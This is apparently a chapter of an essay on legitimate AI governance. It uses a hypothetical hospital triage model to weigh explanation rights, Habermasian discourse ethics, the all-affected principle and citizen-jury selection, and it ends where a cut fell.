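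According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

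If this duty applied to the ward model, setting D would probably fail, since a general description does not tell a patient how the hospital used her own data. Setting C, which gives an exact weight for every input, might fail because patients could not understand it. The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, the kind that leaked information in Ezzeddine and colleagues' experiments. But the duty may not apply, because Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A hospital could argue that a nurse decides who gets which bed, though that argument is weaker if the nurse nearly always follows the score.

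The judgment also prevents companies from refusing access simply by citing secrecy, since a national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Sending disputed material to an authority or court to balance the interests involved works well for a document that names another customer. It works less well for the kind of leak that membership inference detects, because no single explanation contains anyone else's data and the risk appears only when someone analyses the model's behaviour.

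Article 86 of the EU's AI Act sets out a separate right to explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on the output of certain high-risk systems. It would entitle them to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right is tied to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. A ward-monitoring model that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device comes under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 may not help the hospital's patients even where the Act applies.

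## What makes a decision legitimate in deliberative and discourse theory

The law may rule out some of the hospital's settings, but it leaves others open, and the people who lose from the final choice will want to know why they should accept it. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, gave one influential answer. He held that a rule is valid only if the people it affects could agree to it after arguing it through.

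Habermas developed this idea against two simpler views, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* calls decisionism and technocracy. Decisionists think values are subjective and cannot be changed by argument, so leaders must either choose between people's values or add them up. Technocrats treat the goals as fixed and think leaders earn legitimacy by following expert advice on how to reach them. A decisionist hospital might poll patients on how many explanations justify one exposure and adopt the average answer. A technocratic one might let its engineers decide how to minimise complaints. Neither hospital would give people a chance to change their minds. A ward patient who answered the poll by asking for every detail might settle for less after hearing from a woman whose former husband had tried to find out about her treatment.

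### Habermas's three principles

Habermas used "discourse" to mean argument aimed at agreement based on reasons alone. Its rules let anyone take part, question any claim and speak without coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes three principles he built on this idea.

The discourse principle, or (D), dates from 1983 and is unrelated to the hospital's setting D. It applies to norms, which are general rules of conduct such as "hospitals may show patients similar past cases if they remove the names". Under (D), a norm can be valid only if everyone it affects approves of it, or could approve of it, as participants in a practical discourse, meaning a discourse about what people should do. The principle tests whether agreement is possible but doesn't explain how to reach it.

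The universalisation principle, or (U), sets a standard for the argument. Everyone affected must be able to accept the effects that the norm would have on everyone's interests if people generally followed it, and must prefer those effects to those of the known alternatives.

Under the principle of democracy in Habermas's 1992 book *Between Facts and Norms*, a statute is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a discursive lawmaking process that is itself established by law. The test considers the assent of one state's citizens rather than that of everyone affected. It also allows more kinds of reasons than (U) does, including a community's own values and fair compromises.

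Habermas originally justified (U) first and inferred (D) from it. By 1992 he started instead from (D), which he had made general enough to cover legal as well as moral norms, and inferred (U), which became the principle for morality. He also made (U) stronger. The 1983 version gave a condition that every valid norm must meet, whereas under the 1996 version any norm that meets the condition is valid. The later wording mentions people's values as well as their interests and leaves out the comparison with alternatives.

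If the hospital's ward patients like setting A best and its former patients like setting D best, the 1983 comparison rules out every setting, at least as long as people judge by their own interests. Under the later version, setting E could pass if both groups could freely accept it, even though neither likes it best. Because the later version mentions values, a former patient whose religion treats illness as a private family matter can object to exposure even if it would harm her in no other way.

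The principle of democracy does not apply directly to the hospital, because an explanation setting isn't a statute and some former patients may be citizens of other countries. But private organisations may still need legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that organisations using automated decision systems must justify their power for many of the same reasons as the state, since they too affect people's healthcare, work and money. How they should justify it depends on the type of power and the cost of the process. A hospital may therefore need a fair procedure, but nothing like a parliament.

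### Why the derivation of (U) fails

Habermas hoped to justify (U) using two premises that even a moral sceptic would have to accept. The first was the rules of discourse, which people supposedly accept whenever they argue in earnest. He identified these rules by looking for statements that undermine themselves when someone makes them, such as "It is raining but I don't believe it." Trying to convince people by argument that they have no right to argue back is self-undermining in a similar way. The second premise was a minimal idea of what it means to justify a norm. In 1983 he thought that (U) followed logically from the two.

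However, the rules of discourse cover how people argue, while (U) limits what they may conclude. A committee member might believe that the hospital should produce the greatest total benefit. She could invite every former patient to speak, answer every question and pressure nobody, then recommend moving from setting D to setting E because it helps 2,000 more patients a year and exposes only 18 more people, whether or not those 18 could accept it. She would have followed all the rules of discourse and still rejected (U). To show that she is wrong, Habermas would need a further premise, such as the moral claim that a benefit to many people cannot by itself justify a harm to a few, and a sceptic need not grant that claim.

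According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics and almost none of his followers think the derivation works. Habermas gradually backed away from it. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) introduced (U) as "nothing more than a proposal arrived at abductively", meaning he inferred it as the best available explanation of how people justify moral norms.

Habermas also answered the charge that his argument was circular because the rules of discourse already contained the equality he wanted to prove. He replied that the duties to include others and to be truthful apply only within an argument and are not moral duties. This avoids the circle but makes it less clear how rules for argument can produce obligations outside it. Habermas accepted that (U) needed extra support from a theory of how modern societies develop. The philosopher Amy Allen objects that this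 theory treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life. If she is right, the theory is an awkward foundation for a principle that everyone is supposed to be able to accept.

Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher who was at first sympathetic to the project, proposed a simpler foundation, arguing that (U) is redundant and that (D) should rest openly on two moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Universal respect means recognising everyone who can speak and act as entitled to join the moral conversation. Egalitarian reciprocity means that all participants have the same right to speak, raise new topics and ask others for their reasons. By starting from moral premises, she gives up on convincing the sceptic. But that matters little for a hospital that already claims to treat patients as equals, and under her premises it should invite former patients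 because it owes them a hearing.

### Cohen and Dryzek on whose agreement counts

In 1989, the American philosopher Joshua Cohen set out an ideal deliberative procedure in which free and equal people try to settle a question together. They must give reasons for their proposals, and only those reasons determine which proposals succeed. Everyone can propose, criticise and vote, and wealth or power gives nobody a better chance of being heard. The participants aim for consensus but vote if they can't reach it. For Cohen, a decision is democratically legitimate exactly when people reasoning under these conditions could have agreed on it, and real institutions should copy the conditions as closely as they can.

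Cohen starts from the political ideals of freedom and equality, whereas Habermas tried to derive as much as possible from the practice of argument. Cohen objects that the discourse principle, even combined with the idea of law, does not yield a requirement of equal liberty. Defenders of Habermas reply that his concept of the form of law is richer than Cohen allows and includes law's role in coordinating people who no longer share traditions.

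Habermas and Cohen both ask what people *could* accept, so they differ only in part over actual and hypothetical agreement. Habermas insisted that real people should find out what they could accept by arguing with one another. Cohen's ideal is a standard for judging institutions, and someone could try to apply it alone. In the hospital's case, managers who ask themselves what reasonable former patients would accept may imagine former patients who think like managers. Cohen would also want the hospital to hold a real deliberation, but as the best way of approaching the ideal.

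The political scientist John Dryzek pointed out that most people never deliberate about the decisions that affect them, so a theory that requires them all to do so makes nearly every decision illegitimate. His alternative, discursive legitimacy, uses "discourse" differently, to mean a shared way of understanding an issue. In his account, a decision is legitimate to the extent that it responds to the balance of competing discourses in the wider public. That balance must come from reflection by many competent people, not from propaganda or the influence of a few powerful organisations.

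In the hospital's city, some people might think of a medical record as the patient's property. Others might think that patients owe each other help, because everyone's treatment depends on what doctors learned from earlier cases. A third view might be that clinicians should do whatever saves the most lives. One person can hold more than one of these views. Dryzek's standard is much easier to meet than Habermas's, because a panel of 20 people can include all three views but not all 60,000 former patients. However, individuals lose their potential veto under Dryzek's standard. If only four people in the data have a certain rare disease, their concern may never become a public discourse.

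Somewhat like Dryzek, Habermas thought that opinions form in loose public networks and then influence parliament and the administration. The political theorist William Scheuerman objects that Habermas never specified where or how this influence takes effect. The same objection applies to a hospital that promises to "respond to" public views without deciding who will turn them into a setting.

### What kind of question the hospital is asking

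Habermas distinguished pragmatic, ethical and moral questions, and he treated clashes of interest as matters for compromise. "Ethical" has a narrow meaning here and refers to what a good life is for a particular person or community. The hospital's choice raises all of these issues. Suppose that a panel has voted 16 to 4 on each of the following:

| Kind of question | Example from the hospital | What makes an answer legitimate | What the 16–4 vote is worth |
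|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic: which means suit a given goal? | Which method gives equally good explanations with fewer exposures? | Sound evidence | Very little, because engineers can measure the answer |
| Ethical: how do we want to live? | Do people here regard medical records as something they share for each other's benefit? | Members of the community recognise the answer as their own | Evidence of how members see themselves, with no authority over outsiders |
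| Moral: what is equally good for all? | May the hospital show one patient's case to another without permission? | Reasons that everyone affected could accept | Not enough if the four have an objection that nobody can answer |
| Clash of interests: who gives way, and for what? | Should the hospital or the developer pay for extra privacy work? | A compromise that the parties reach by fair bargaining | Enough only if the bargaining was fair and the parties had agreed to vote |

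People may accept a compromise for different reasons. Habermas contrasts an agreement, where the reasons convince everyone, with a contract, where each side accepts the terms from its own point of view. The developer might pay for privacy work to keep a customer, and the hospital might accept a higher price because it fears a scandal, without either having to persuade the other. But such a deal is not enough if the hospital wants to tell former patients that exposing them is *right*.

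Whether a question is classed as ethical or moral can determine which settings remain available. Suppose the city has a long tradition of donating blood, organs and medical data, and residents on the panel choose setting A because it fits that tradition. Their choice might be legitimate if the question is ethical. But many of the people in the training data have moved away, and others never shared the tradition, so if the question is moral, a local custom cannot justify exposing them. For Habermas, no community value can outweigh a valid moral norm, so the panel would have to settle the moral limits first. If it found that everyone could accept a ban on showing identifiable cases without permission, setting A would be ruled out, and the panel could choose between D, E and F. Setting F would raise another moral question, because it protects former patients by letting the model miss more emergencies.

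Several critics, including Benhabib and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, argue that Habermas cannot keep moral and ethical questions apart. The hospital's case supports them. The harm from exposing someone's psychiatric diagnosis depends partly on how her community regards mental illness, so the panel has to understand local values before it can judge what is equally good for all. Habermas acknowledged a link of this kind but did not think it threatened the distinction. The categories are still useful for asking what a given vote can justify, but participants should be able to dispute them, because a developer that labels a choice "technical" takes it off the panel's agenda.

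Benhabib also criticised the focus on justice for leaving out care and responsibility for particular people. For example, a nurse who stays late to explain a frightening score is acting out of care for her patient rather than applying a rule that everyone could accept. One reply is that participants in discourse must already take up the perspectives of particular people, and that discourse would be pointless if they didn't. This is persuasive when those people are present. But the nurse has probably never met the woman whose old record helped to train the model, and a procedure that relied on care alone would tend to favour the patient being treated.

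### Objections to agreement as the test

The philosopher Christopher McMahon questions whether a group can judge a norm together. On a weak reading of (U), people judge independently whether a norm serves everyone's interests, and their judgements coincide. On a strong reading, which McMahon attributes to Habermas, they make a single collective judgement. McMahon considers the strong reading incoherent. If everyone must suspend judgement until the others have decided, nobody has a reason to judge the norm from their own perspective. It also becomes impossible to break a norm. Suppose a panel agrees that staff must not look up past patients out of curiosity, and a nurse later does so because she has changed her mind. Her change of mind ends the agreement, so the norm is no longer valid and nobody can say that she did anything wrong.

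Habermas leaves room for individual judgement: he writes that an agreement depends on each person's own "yes" or "no", which nobody else can supply. His principles also concern what people *could* agree to, so one nurse's change of mind need not cancel a norm that still has good reasons behind it. These replies make it possible to hold the nurse to the rule, but they bring Habermas closer to the weak reading, on which discussion improves each person's judgement without producing a separate group judgement. The weak reading is probably enough for a hospital panel.

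Another objection is that letting participants speak for absent people weakens Habermas's case for real dialogue. He allowed it because no discussion can include everyone a norm affects. In the extreme case, two people could represent everybody, including people not yet born, and their conversation would differ little from one person imagining everyone's point of view. Habermas associated that method with the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant and claimed that real dialogue was superior to it. By this reasoning, if advocates are good enough, the hospital could save money by asking one thoughtful privacy researcher to speak for all 60,000 former patients.

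The best reply draws on Habermas's objection to Kant that people with different histories and beliefs cannot reliably imagine themselves into each other's situations. The researcher might worry about insurers, while a former patient worries about her brother-in-law, who works at the hospital. Eight former patients on the panel could correct the researcher on points like this. Dialogue therefore keeps a practical advantage, but only one of degree. That advantage shrinks as the proportion of absent people grows, because nobody can correct an advocate who speaks for patients who have died.

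Panel members can also still disagree after four days of argument without being selfish or confused. Some may think 100 explanations justify one exposure, while others would require 200. Moving from setting D to setting E helps about 111 patients for each person exposed, so the first group will choose E and the second will choose D. Cohen would let them vote, and Habermas would let them seek a fair compromise where no shared reason is available. Either way, the losers would have to accept a decision they still think is wrong.

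They might do so because they had a fair hearing and can reopen the question later. Reopening the question corrects some mistakes better than others. If the panel wrongly chooses D, the hospital can improve its explanations the following year, though some patients will have gone without them in the meantime. If the panel wrongly chooses E, the hospital can prevent future leaks but cannot make a leaked diagnosis private again. The promise of another vote gives less reassurance to a minority that fears irreversible harm, which is an argument for requiring more than a bare majority before the hospital increases exposure.

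Agonists, the best known of whom is the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, object to consensus as an aim. They think conflict is a permanent part of politics and any consensus reflects the balance of power and excludes somebody. In their view, a healthy democracy gives opponents ways to keep fighting without treating each other as enemies. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* notes that AI companies' efforts to gather public input draw heavily on deliberative theory, which favors structure and order, and argues that the public must be able to contest how a company governs its AI. A hospital, for example, could hold a polite four-day panel and then use the result to dismiss a protest by former patients as uninformed.

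In his early work, Habermas described a similar danger, in which public relations had turned public debate into applause for decisions that the powerful had already made. His rules also allow anyone to challenge any claim, including a claim that the matter is closed. So the agonist objection counts mainly against procedures that offer no way to object after the panel has finished. It does not show how to choose a setting. The model has to give patients some kind of explanation while the argument continues, and whoever chooses that explanation exercises power over people who disagree.

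### Public reason, publicity and good outcomes

Some accounts of legitimacy put less weight on participation. Public reason, which John Rawls did much to develop, requires people with power to justify rules on grounds that every reasonable person could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. The hospital would have to defend both the values in its model and the factual claims behind it on such grounds. It could not justify leaving patients with rare diseases exposed by saying that they are too few to cause trouble. Public reason also limits complaints, so a donor who used to get the best bed as a favour could not object that the model had ended the practice.

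However, public reason, like a list of principles, does not settle the choice between D and E. It excludes bad arguments for a setting, but reasonable people could accept both explanation and privacy as grounds. It also does not determine who makes the choice.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar treats explanation as a condition of legitimacy. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives when they cannot do the same in return. People who exercise it need proper authority and must follow limited, consistent and contestable procedures. The community that authorises them must also be able to tell that they meet these requirements. In one of Lazar's examples, a town secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record of their names. A constable who orders someone to pick up litter cannot show that he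 has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

Lazar therefore thinks organisations owe explanations primarily to the political community, in a form that a reasonably competent citizen can use, whereas many writers think they owe them mainly to the person a decision is about. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data trained it, whether small changes in the input would reverse its results, and who is responsible for it. The hospital could publish much of this without revealing anything about individual former patients. It could also show sensitive material to the community's representatives in a secure place, as Lazar proposes for military systems.

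Lazar's duty therefore conflicts with privacy much less than a patient's wish for a detailed personal explanation does, but it doesn't remove that wish. Lazar also holds that people who face an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and defend themselves. A patient at the far end of the corridor could reasonably ask for that.

One objection is that most people would choose a medical treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar replies that medicine is special because trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. For ward patients, the hospital's model has these features to a fair degree, since the hospital can count the emergencies that the model misses. Former patients, however, gain nothing from the model's accuracy, and the developer's interests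 may conflict with theirs. So the hospital has less excuse for secrecy about how it uses old records than for a score that nobody can fully explain.

A consent form would not solve the problem either. Lazar points out that data from people who consent can support inferences about people who do not, and that consent carries moral weight only if there is a reasonable alternative. A patient with a hereditary disease cannot consent for her sister, and a patient in an emergency has no real alternative. Publicity lets people check a decision and object to it, but it does not give them a part in making it. Lazar leaves their participation to whatever process authorises the hospital, which for a public hospital may be an election that did not address explanation settings.

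Outcome-based views judge a procedure by its results. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) discusses a version in which accuracy and fairness alone make algorithmic referral decisions legitimate. This is plausible when a decision has a right answer that someone can check. The hospital can check whether a patient becomes dangerously ill within two days, so it can compare the model with its nurses and use whichever predicts better. No such check can settle whether 111 explanations justify one exposure. An outcome-based view might therefore justify using the model without determining its explanation setting.

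Wielinga and Buijsman argue that participation matters even when it doesn't improve the outcome, because it affects how people stand in relation to one another. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable say in return. They also cite research showing that people care about having a voice and about whether decision-makers take their needs seriously. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, people saw an algorithm's division of goods as fairer when groups could discuss and change it, although 80 per cent of the groups left it as it was. Explaining how the algorithm divided the goods did not have this effect.

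The experiment is suggestive, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that discussion may instead have shown people that the division was already the best available. The experiment also measured only perceived fairness, while the argument from domination does not depend on what people perceive. That argument fits former patients well, since the hospital and the developer can change the risks these patients face, and the patients can do nothing comparable in return.

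### The case against democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people more deeply in more decisions about AI. Wielinga and Buijsman reply to several of Himmelreich's objections, including the claim that AI doesn't create a new need for democratic legitimacy because it always operates within an institution that already has the relevant power. They answer that social media networks and search engines have their enormous influence only because of their algorithms. That answer does not help much with the hospital, which was assigning beds long before it had a model. But the old way of assigning beds did not put former patients' records at risk, so existing oversight of the ward may not cover the part of the decision that matters most to those patients.

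Himmelreich also considers participation redundant where democratic states already regulate AI. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, would not be a democratic decision to let companies replace their translators. They accept that further participation is in principle unnecessary where a democratic law explicitly settles a question, if the lawmakers properly considered the people affected. European law might exclude some of the hospital's settings, but it leaves the choice among the rest open.

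Another objection is that participation takes time, money and connections, which the most disadvantaged people have less of, so the process may favour those who are already well off. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who cannot take part. Payment would help a former patient who would otherwise lose a day's wages, but the hospital would still need advocates for patients on the ward who are too ill to sit through a meeting and are among those with the most at stake.

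Finally, Himmelreich argues that democracy is poorly suited to fixing the injustices that prompt people to demand it, such as discriminatory hiring software, because participation won't necessarily fix them. Wielinga and Buijsman think that a process which effectively represents oppressed groups probably would help, though they allow that other remedies may work better. Without effective representation, participation could make things worse. For example, a panel that consists mostly of current patients and decides by simple majority could vote to expose people with rare diseases even more than the developer would have.

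Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They also observe that people still disagree about what democratising AI means, and the strength of Himmelreich's objections depends on which meaning is used. The objections are convincing against a plan to consult the public on every default in every product, which would exhaust volunteers and mostly duplicate the work of regulators, but weaker against a single, paid panel on a choice that shifts risk onto people who are not customers, may not be local voters and have no other say in it.

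## Who must take part and what equal participation requires

A hospital that convenes a paid panel on its explanation settings must first decide who belongs on it. Habermas's principles refer to everyone a norm affects, but they include no method for finding those people or dealing with the absence of those who cannot come. The hospital must also make sure the members who attend can influence the result, which is harder than giving each a turn to speak.

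### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, and note that many people credit its modern use to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also noticed it could imply that people who pay more tax might deserve more say, and that Latin Americans might deserve a vote in the United States because its politics affects them profoundly.

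The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to people who must obey an authority. Ward patients are to some extent under the hospital's authority, but a former patient who has moved away is not, so the all-subjected principle would give her no claim to a seat. Under the all-affected principle, the risk to her record is enough. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists data production among four grounds for community participation in AI, so she might also deserve a say because her record was used to build the model, even if that record were perfectly safe.

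Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that the principle makes sense only if it is greatly expanded. If it covered only the people a decision actually affects, nobody could list the members beforehand, because whom the decision affects depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who is in the group. Suppose a panel with many former patients chose setting D, which exposes almost nobody. A critic could say afterwards that the former patients had little at stake and should not have taken part, but without them the panel might have chosen A.

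Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. A hospital panel could in theory recommend selling the model abroad, or scrapping it and hiring more nurses, so the panel would have to include foreign patients, taxpayers and job applicants. By this reasoning, everyone in the world should have a vote on everything, and Goodin accepts this as the ideal. He thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest in a question will vote at random and make no difference to the outcome.

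That may be true on average, but it is unreliable in a small group. Suppose six members of an 18-person panel have a stake and favour setting E by four votes to two, while the other 12 vote by coin toss. Those 12 votes would reverse the six members' majority about 19 per cent of the time and produce a tie another 19 per cent. People without a stake may also follow the most confident speaker instead of voting at random.

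Other philosophers would include fewer people. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the version that covers only people actually affected. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, rejects both that version and Goodin's, and instead bases inclusion on the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Applied to a hospital, this rule gives a manageable list: current and likely future patients, people in the training data, relatives who share a hereditary disease with them, and staff. But it is difficult to decide what counts as foreseeable. Before Shokri and colleagues' experiments in 2019, a hospital could in good faith have left former patients off the list because it did not know that explanations might expose them.

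### Deciding who decides

Somebody still has to write the list. The hospital could put it to a vote, but it would first have to decide who could vote, and then who could vote on that decision. Arrhenius shows in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* how often this regress comes up in practice. In a referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm, for example, only city residents could vote, although many suburban residents regularly commuted in. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about its own boundaries, and Dahl largely agreed.

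Arrhenius is less pessimistic. He distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal, such as the fair distribution of power. A group cannot use the method to choose its own first members, but anyone can use the ideal to judge a proposed list of members. A list without former patients would be unfair by that standard, whoever wrote it.

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, analysed 56 publications and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. They found that the owners of AI projects often decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each would play and whether the group had to reach a consensus. The hospital has to draw up the first list of participants, but it could publish the list with reasons and let anyone it has omitted appeal to an outside body. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected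 principle that would help. They treat harm to people who have no influence over a decision as a reason to investigate, even if the remedy turns out to be something other than a vote.

### Whether a bigger stake should bring more power

The list treats a man who once broke his wrist and a woman with HIV as having equal claims. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose instead that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. They think equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. Suppose 12 members of a panel would each gain one unit of benefit from setting A and six would each lose four. A wins 12 to 6 if votes are equal, but loses 24 to 12 if they are weighted by stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would call the first result disrespectful to the six, because people with much less at stake have overruled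 them.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar rule with a case of three people and three decisions. Each decision matters greatly to one person and slightly to the other two, who oppose her. Weighted votes let each person win the decision that matters most to her, which she would lose if votes were equal. Goodin and Tanasoca prefer to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across all the decisions that affect them. Under their rule, a woman who used most of her power on the hospital's settings would have less left for housing policy.

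Angell and Huseby respond to the worry that the developer could claim the heaviest vote because rich people and companies have more money at stake. They argue that a large sum of money is not necessarily a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it.

Measuring the stakes is a bigger problem for the hospital. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that a majority vote with the right weights ranks the options by a standard of social good that gives priority to the worse off, provided that everyone votes according to their interests. But to set those weights, the hospital would need to know how much each option would help or harm each person, in a common unit. It would then already know how many explanations justify one exposure, and the panel would have little left to decide. Stakes are more useful for allocating seats, where a rough judgement is enough.

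### People who do not know or cannot come

Many people in the training data don't know they are in it, so they would not recognise themselves in an invitation to "anyone whose record helped to train the model". The hospital has their old addresses, but a letter could reveal to a husband who opens it that his wife was once a patient. It would be safer to write to a random sample of all local households and ask volunteers in confidence whether the hospital had ever treated them, though this would miss everyone who has moved away.

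*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for situations like this, where an organisation wants to train a model on data it already holds and cannot practically ask each person. A randomly selected group would hear from the company and other interested parties, then agree, refuse or set conditions on everyone's behalf. Organisers might select members for their attitudes to privacy as well as their age or income, and some marginalised groups might need to make separate decisions. Kyi and colleagues present the design as speculative and have yet to test it. It also stretches the meaning of "consent", because a former patient who has never heard of the assembly has not agreed to anything. The assembly's decision can bind her only if the procedure is legitimate for some other reason.

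Some people could not take part even if they knew about the process, including patients who are too ill, small children and people whose records will train next year's model. Goodin suggests guardians for people who cannot vote. A good guardian knows what is in the person's interests and is willing to act on it, and societies usually look for both qualities in close family or friends. This works tolerably well for decisions about a sick child's treatment. It may work badly for medical privacy, because the people closest to a patient may be those she most wants to hide a diagnosis from. In that case, an advocate who has talked to many people with the condition but knows none of their families is probably a better choice.

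Delgado and colleagues found that some projects used much weaker substitutes. One project on educational AI asked teachers to think as if they were children. In another, a participant trained a model of their preferences, which would then vote on their behalf for an unspecified time, even if those preferences changed.

### Filling 18 seats

Suppose the hospital chooses a jury of 18, and 2 per cent of former patients, or 1,200 people, have a condition whose disclosure would seriously harm them. If the hospital draws all the jurors at random from former patients, each seat has a 98 per cent chance of going to somebody outside this group. The chance that the jury includes nobody from the group is therefore 0.98¹⁸, or 69.5 per cent. The chance of exactly one member is 25.5 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 5 per cent. The hospital would need 149 seats to have a 95 per cent chance of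 including at least one.

A real draw could easily do worse. Flanigan and Volić (2026) explain in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that some groups accept invitations less often than others, which skews the pool of volunteers. If people in the 2 per cent group volunteer half as often as everyone else, they make up only 1 per cent of the volunteers, and the chance of a jury without any of them rises to 83 per cent. Letting anyone attend does not solve the problem either. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) found that only about one in 1,000 registered voters takes part in a local city council meeting in a given year. As in other open calls, the participants were disproportionately older, white and male. They were also more likely to own their homes.

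Stratified selection sets a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group, then draws members at random within those limits. The method is now routine, and organisers used Panelot, a free website for such draws, to select 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025. But the limits must be whole numbers, and a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population is due only 0.36 of a seat on an 18-member panel. Rounding the minimum down to zero means the group is not guaranteed a seat. Rounding it up to one gives the group 5.6 per cent of the panel, nearly triple its share of the population, but leaves it with nobody if that member drops out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found substantially higher dropout among groups that tended to be financially and socially marginalised.

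Organisers also have to choose the right traits for their quotas. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,151 people in the UK which of two hypothetical assembly members would represent them better. Shared party affiliation mattered more than any demographic trait for a general assembly, as did shared concern about the climate for a climate assembly. The researchers then treated these respondents as volunteers and drew panels from them by computer. Panels that met quotas for demographics and party matched the volunteers' spread of climate concern no better than purely random panels did. Adding a quota for climate concern made the match much closer.

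A hospital jury with a perfect balance of ages, sexes and incomes could still lean heavily one way on privacy. Asking about views on privacy on the sign-up form would help to correct this, although the people who guard their privacy most closely may not fill it in. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) describes an algorithm that estimates how likely different people are to volunteer and compensates for the differences. If it overestimates how likely a group is to volunteer, that group's chance of selection will be too small.

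The hospital could instead reserve seats for stakeholders, such as two for an association of people with the condition. The two would have each other's support, but the association might send people whose position is already fixed. The hospital could also invite an advocate to speak as a witness, without a vote.

| Method | Members from the 2 per cent group on a jury of 18 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
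| Random selection | None, about 70% of the time | Small groups depend on luck |
| Stratified selection with a minimum of one | One, unless she drops out | She may be isolated, and organisers must know about her condition |
| Two stakeholder seats | Two | They may not be free to change their minds |
| An advocate | None | The group has a voice but no vote |

A mixed jury would probably serve the hospital best, perhaps with eight ward patients, eight former patients, two people with sensitive conditions and an advocate for those who cannot attend. Allocating seats by headcount would give the year's 5,000 ward patients one seat and the 60,000 former patients 17. But the setting affects every ward patient's explanation, whereas even setting A would expose only 40 former patients in 10,000, so equal numbers are a defensible guess at the two groups' stakes. The jury should not describe itself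 as a representative sample of the city.

### Checking the rules of discourse

Symmetric participation means that all affected parties have an equal chance to enter the discussion, speak, question and object without coercion. Habermas borrowed a set of rules for this from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them. Each rule suggests something an observer could check in a real meeting.

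| Rule of discourse | What an observer could check in the hospital's jury |
|---|---|
| Everyone able to speak and act may take part | How many people from each group accept, attend and stay until the last day |
| Everyone may question any claim | Who puts questions to the witnesses, and whether they get answers |
| Everyone may introduce any claim | What happens when a member proposes a new setting or a new way to count harm |
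| Everyone may express attitudes, desires and needs | Whether the facilitator lets a member describe a fear without demanding an argument |
| No coercion, internal or external, may prevent any of this | Who interrupts whom, and whether a secret ballot gives a different result from a show of hands |

Coercion is the hardest to observe. A patient who expects to see the same consultant next month might keep quiet without anyone threatening her, and the transcript would record only that she did not object. Private interviews afterwards might uncover this if the interviewers did not work for the hospital. High agreement is weak evidence that members spoke freely. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of mini-publics in which three-quarters of the proposed policies had the support of more than 90 per cent of members, a figure that either good deliberation or quiet conformity could produce.

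A meeting could pass all these checks and still be unequal. In *What Sort of Political Equality Does Deliberative Democracy Require?* (1997), the political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson argued that participants need an equal opportunity to influence the outcome, which requires the resources and abilities to put their reasons persuasively as well as equal permission to speak. Suppose each member of the jury may speak for ten minutes. A retired barrister uses hers to propose a rule, which the jury adopts. A cleaner whose son's data is in the training set spends nine minutes trying to explain why removing names would not protect him, and then the facilitator moves on. Gaps in technical knowledge make this inequality worse.

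Knight and Johnson's standard is equal opportunity, so a member who changes nobody's mind has not necessarily been treated unjustly, since her argument may have been weak. This standard is harder to check than speaking time because the observer has to judge why a proposal failed. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) also puts being heard above equal speaking time, because some people need longer to express themselves. It proposes letting participants use the language of their choice.

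### Whose arguments get heard

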